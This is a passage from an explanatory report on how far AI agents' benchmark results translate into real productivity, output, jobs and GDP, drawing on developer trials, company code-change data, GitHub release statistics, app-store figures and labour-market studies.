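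Even the longest tasks end when the agent delivers its work. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such tasks from work that stays open because other people must approve it or later events may require changes. For example, an architect may have to revise a plan after the planning office rejects it. The RLI excludes projects that require direct contact with the client or long-term evaluation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents and concluded that even high scores would not mean AI could do whole digital jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained.

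Most occupations have little or no benchmark coverage. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with a US government list of 923 occupations. Only 208 of the occupations had at least one task with five or more test questions. These included 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries.

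Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It researched the course, wrote a piece on each of 35 major works and built a website. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months. He found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the next was childish. Fable also wrote confident readings of the poems that took no account of what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but hadn't identified any of them itself.

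Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, also asked Fable to start a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable planned a newsletter for equipment sales representatives about upcoming park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had presented such a plan at the end of a semester. But he stopped the experiment at a demonstration, partly because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them good value.

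## Effects on productivity, output and jobs

Mollick's newsletter had to go through several other stages before it could earn money. Somebody has to decide exactly what an agent should make, check the result, fix the faults, and fit it into the rest of the business, such as billing and customer support. Then people have to buy it. An agent that does its part in an hour instead of three weeks saves no time at the other stages, and can lengthen them by producing more to check.

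### Why faster coding doesn't mean an equally fast project

Suppose coding takes up 30% of a project and becomes ten times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/10) = 1.37

If coding takes 30 hours of a 100-hour project and an agent does it ten times faster, the project would take 73 hours. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 70. If checking the agent's code adds ten hours, the project takes 83 hours and is only 1.2 times faster. If checking adds 27 hours, the agent saves no time.

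Giving agents a larger share of a project helps far more than making them faster at coding. If they did 80% of the work ten times faster, a 100-hour project would take 28 hours, a speed-up of 3.6. This is the main reason weeks-long tasks matter economically, because an agent that can handle design, testing and integration removes delays that would remain if only coding got faster.

The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they tend to do more of whatever has become quicker to do. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had been 30% of their work and nothing else had changed, their output could have risen by at most 43%. They must therefore be writing more code for each result, spending more of their time on code, or also getting help from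 AI with other work.

Kwa concludes that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, if a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. That condition is doubtful, because the maintainers in METR's study often rejected AI-written code for being verbose. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

### METR's trials with developers

METR's first randomised trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested the AI tools of early 2025, but it shows how badly people can misjudge their own gains. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could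 use AI on each one.

In METR's trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. It provides little evidence about long tasks, because METR asked the developers to split up anything that would take more than two hours.

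METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably also discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

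If developers hold back a few tasks from a trial, it can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 13.8, a saving of 31%. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial finds a saving of 10%. Developers probably hold back long tasks first, since losing AI for a three-week project is much worse than losing it for an afternoon.

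Developers also worked on one task while an agent worked on another, so they found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

METR's later pilot avoids the refusals because everyone gets AI and only the model varies. METR found that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 did in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. But this estimate comes from a single task with an easily measured result, a program's running time, and the pilot can't show how either model compares with no AI.

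Surveys can cover far more kinds of work. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their speed and the value of what they produced. The median answer for speed was that they worked 3 times as fast. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken three working days by hand. That is 24 times as fast, but the researcher would never have spent three days on it, and the project might have gone just as well without it.

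Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their own gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### A company that doubled its code changes

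In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double, within a year, the number of code changes they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer merged 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

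AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output after starting to use AI with that developer's earlier output and with coworkers' output in the same month, and estimated that AI raised the number of changes by 46%. Two methods that compare AI users only with people who hadn't yet started gave initial gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use, but the true size is uncertain because the developers chose when to start.

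The developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance.

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But this share is a coarse measure, because code can be slow or hard to maintain for years without anyone undoing it. He and colleagues also had no data on outages or defects.

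Checking became the bottleneck. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many changes in total, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. Even so, people were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before (3.1 × 0.68 / 0.89 = 2.4). The number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold:

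3.1 × 0.32 / 0.11 = 9.0

Where people did review changes, they more often approved them without comment. The company has removed a bottleneck if the automated reviewers are good, but if they are too lenient, it will have to deal later with the problems they missed.

The company was a favourable place to try this because it had no limits on AI spending and a lot of recent code. Using AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. The gain in older projects was 12% and not statistically significant. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per change rose more than tenfold.

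Junior and senior engineers gained about equally, unlike in older data. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that estimated programmers' productivity had risen 3.6% by the end of 2024, with all of the gain coming from experienced users.

Little of this increase could have come from agents doing weeks of work at a time. In April 2026 the developers were active on about 15 days, so they produced roughly three changes per active day, half of them no longer than 61 lines. A long project could be split into dozens of small changes, but the data don't show which changes belong together.

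### From code to software that people use

Developers report doing in minutes what used to take them a day, according to MIT Sloan. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) investigated how much this speedup increases the software that reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

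They estimated separate effects for tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. The table shows the sum of the three effects.

| Measure | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5× |
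| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Excluding agents that work on their own, Demirer and colleagues found that AI increased coding activity, measured in commits, by about 140% and releases by 30%. The usual summary compares the 30% with a 180% rise in commits that includes those agents, which slightly exaggerates how much of the added activity fails to reach releases. The researchers couldn't isolate the agents' effect on releases, which is the effect most relevant to long tasks.

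Developers often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy, which could make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two tools that don't use AI. People who bought a GitHub subscription had a burst of extra activity that then disappeared, while people who adopted the packaging tool Docker settled at 23% more commits. Even if timing explained all of that 23%, it would account for only a small part of the effect of AI.

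To explain why gains shrink between code and releases, Demirer and colleagues treat software as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With their estimates and the standard formula for this kind of model, if human effort stays the same and the input to a stage grows by a factor of x, the stage's output grows by a factor of:

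(0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

As x becomes very large, the first term approaches zero and output grows by a factor of 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59, so even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. The gain shrinks at each later stage, and by the fifth, releases, it is about 9%. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, more than unlimited code would, presumably because they also help with later stages. This fits the earlier calculation, in which doing more of the project mattered more than coding faster.

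The number of new iPhone and iPad apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome browser extensions more than doubled. But the total use of each month's new releases in their first three months didn't rise on the Apple, Google Play or Chrome stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

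Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the additional apps do little for users, which may be too strong. The share of Apple apps that found at least a small audience fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of new apps roughly doubled, so the number with an audience may have grown. It is also unclear whether the new apps are worse or people just don't have time to find and try them.

App stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Nobody knows how much the skipped purchases were worth or whether the replacements worked well. The figures Malo and colleagues collected don't yet show weaker demand for commercial software. Purchased software's share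 of US investment rose, and installations of the commercial programs they tracked grew.

Only one of these sources on output measures anything close to a long task. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex and asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, the estimates for one contributor's changes totaled more than 24 hours, or three ordinary working days.

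People working with agents produced this output, and customers use it. However, several small changes can add up to 24 hours, and a change accepted on one day may have taken all of the previous week. The human times are also AI estimates, which may be too high, as they seemed to be for WeirdML.

### Adoption and profits

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16% use it daily.

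These figures can't be linked to long tasks, because a firm that uses a chatbot to edit emails counts as much as one that gives agents three-week projects. Daily use is a slightly better sign, but someone might ask 20 quick questions a day and never delegate anything.

Companies' profits have changed less than their use of AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This measure could easily miss growth, because a company whose gain from AI rose from 1% of profit to 10% would be counted the same way both times. Competition can also pass the benefit to customers. If AI makes every web designer twice as fast, prices may fall until designers' profits are back where they started. McKinsey's question also doesn't distinguish long tasks from short ones.

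### Call centres and young workers

Call centres are one of the few industries where employment has fallen as AI has spread. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, reports that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who move on find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

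The timing suggests that AI may have caused the decline but doesn't prove it, and the decline isn't happening everywhere. The Philippine industry association says its companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

A year of call-centre work is thousands of short tasks in METR's sense, because most calls last minutes and one caller's problem has little to do with the next. AI can therefore affect many jobs without being able to do tasks that take people weeks, and lower call-centre employment is not evidence that it can do them.

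Evidence on young workers differs between countries. In the US, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

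Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause other than AI, such as a weak economy. Such a cause could also explain part of the decline elsewhere, although the comparison between more and less exposed occupations makes this less likely in France.

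None of the three studies can show that agents are taking over long assignments. A job's exposure depends on whether AI could help with its tasks, not on how long those tasks take. The French decline also began when the best models could only do tasks that take people a few minutes, so ability on long tasks can't have started it. If that ability begins to affect hiring, the fall should be largest in junior jobs built around self-contained projects lasting days or weeks, such as writing a first version of a program or a research report. Testing this would require data on how long each job's tasks take.

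### National productivity

The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3% so far. The gain is small relative to the investment because most of the money goes on imports. He puts it at about 0.6% when he includes the stock market boom that came with the building. These figures measure spending on AI and the effects of higher share prices, so they would be the same even if the data centres never did any useful work. Furman calls the signs that AI has made workers more productive "debatable and not large".

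Large gains for some workers would still be hard to see in national data. Suppose that the 16% of employees who use AI daily each produced 10% more, and that nobody else's output changed. If all employees had previously produced equal amounts, national output would rise by 1.6%. Spread over three years, that is about half a percentage point a year, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary change in productivity growth. GDP also combines everything the economy produces, so it can't be used to tell whether any gain came from week-long projects or five-minute tasks.

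### Slow adoption or overstated ability

There are two common explanations for why AI's economic effects are so much smaller than its benchmark results would suggest. One is that agents are already capable of a lot more but companies are slow to adopt them and reorganise around them. The other is that benchmarks overstate how much usable work agents can do. They lead to different predictions:

| Situation | If adoption is slow | If benchmarks overstate ability |
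|---|---|---|
| A company has used the best agents heavily for a year or more | It gets large gains and needs few corrections | Its staff still correct or redo much of the work |
| Developers stop releasing better models | Gains keep growing for years as companies adapt | Gains soon level off |
| Benchmark scores rise sharply | Output rises after a delay | Output rises only if people also accept more of the work |
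| Companies use agents for work that is hard to check | Results catch up with coding as staff gain experience | Results stay behind coding until the models improve |

He et al.'s month-by-month estimates are consistent with slow adoption: developers who used AI produced 1.5 times as many changes after three months and twice as many after nine. He et al. compare this with computers in the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after companies had reorganised their work and staff had learned new skills.

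But the models also improved during those nine months. When He and colleagues tried to separate the two causes, a made-up model release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so their data can't show how much of the change came from better models.

Demirer and colleagues think better models mattered more than practice. Among developers who took up Claude Code as soon as it came out, the gain fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released. Developers who took up line completion in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same for months, didn't gain more as they got used to it. The line completion result is a weak test for agents, because there is far less to learn about accepting a suggested line than about delegating a project.

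Evidence from AI companies points more to overstated ability than to slow adoption. Staff at OpenAI use agents heavily, yet the agents still fail or need help with most day-long tasks, which slow adoption can't explain. Hong and colleagues suggest that partly acceptable work adds little value because a person still has to evaluate it and fix every mistake. If so, the economic effect of better models should come in jumps, as they become good enough to take over one task after another.

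Slow adoption is a better explanation for the national figures. Three quarters of US businesses don't use AI, so better models could not have raised their productivity directly. Old data also account for some of the gap. The records used by He and colleagues stop in April 2026, before Fable 5 and GPT-6, and a new model takes months to affect releases and longer to affect profits.

Neither explanation accounts for why use of new apps stayed flat, because the developers of those apps had adopted AI and had finished and published them. People have limited time for apps, and a company that can build twice as many products may not find twice as many buyers.
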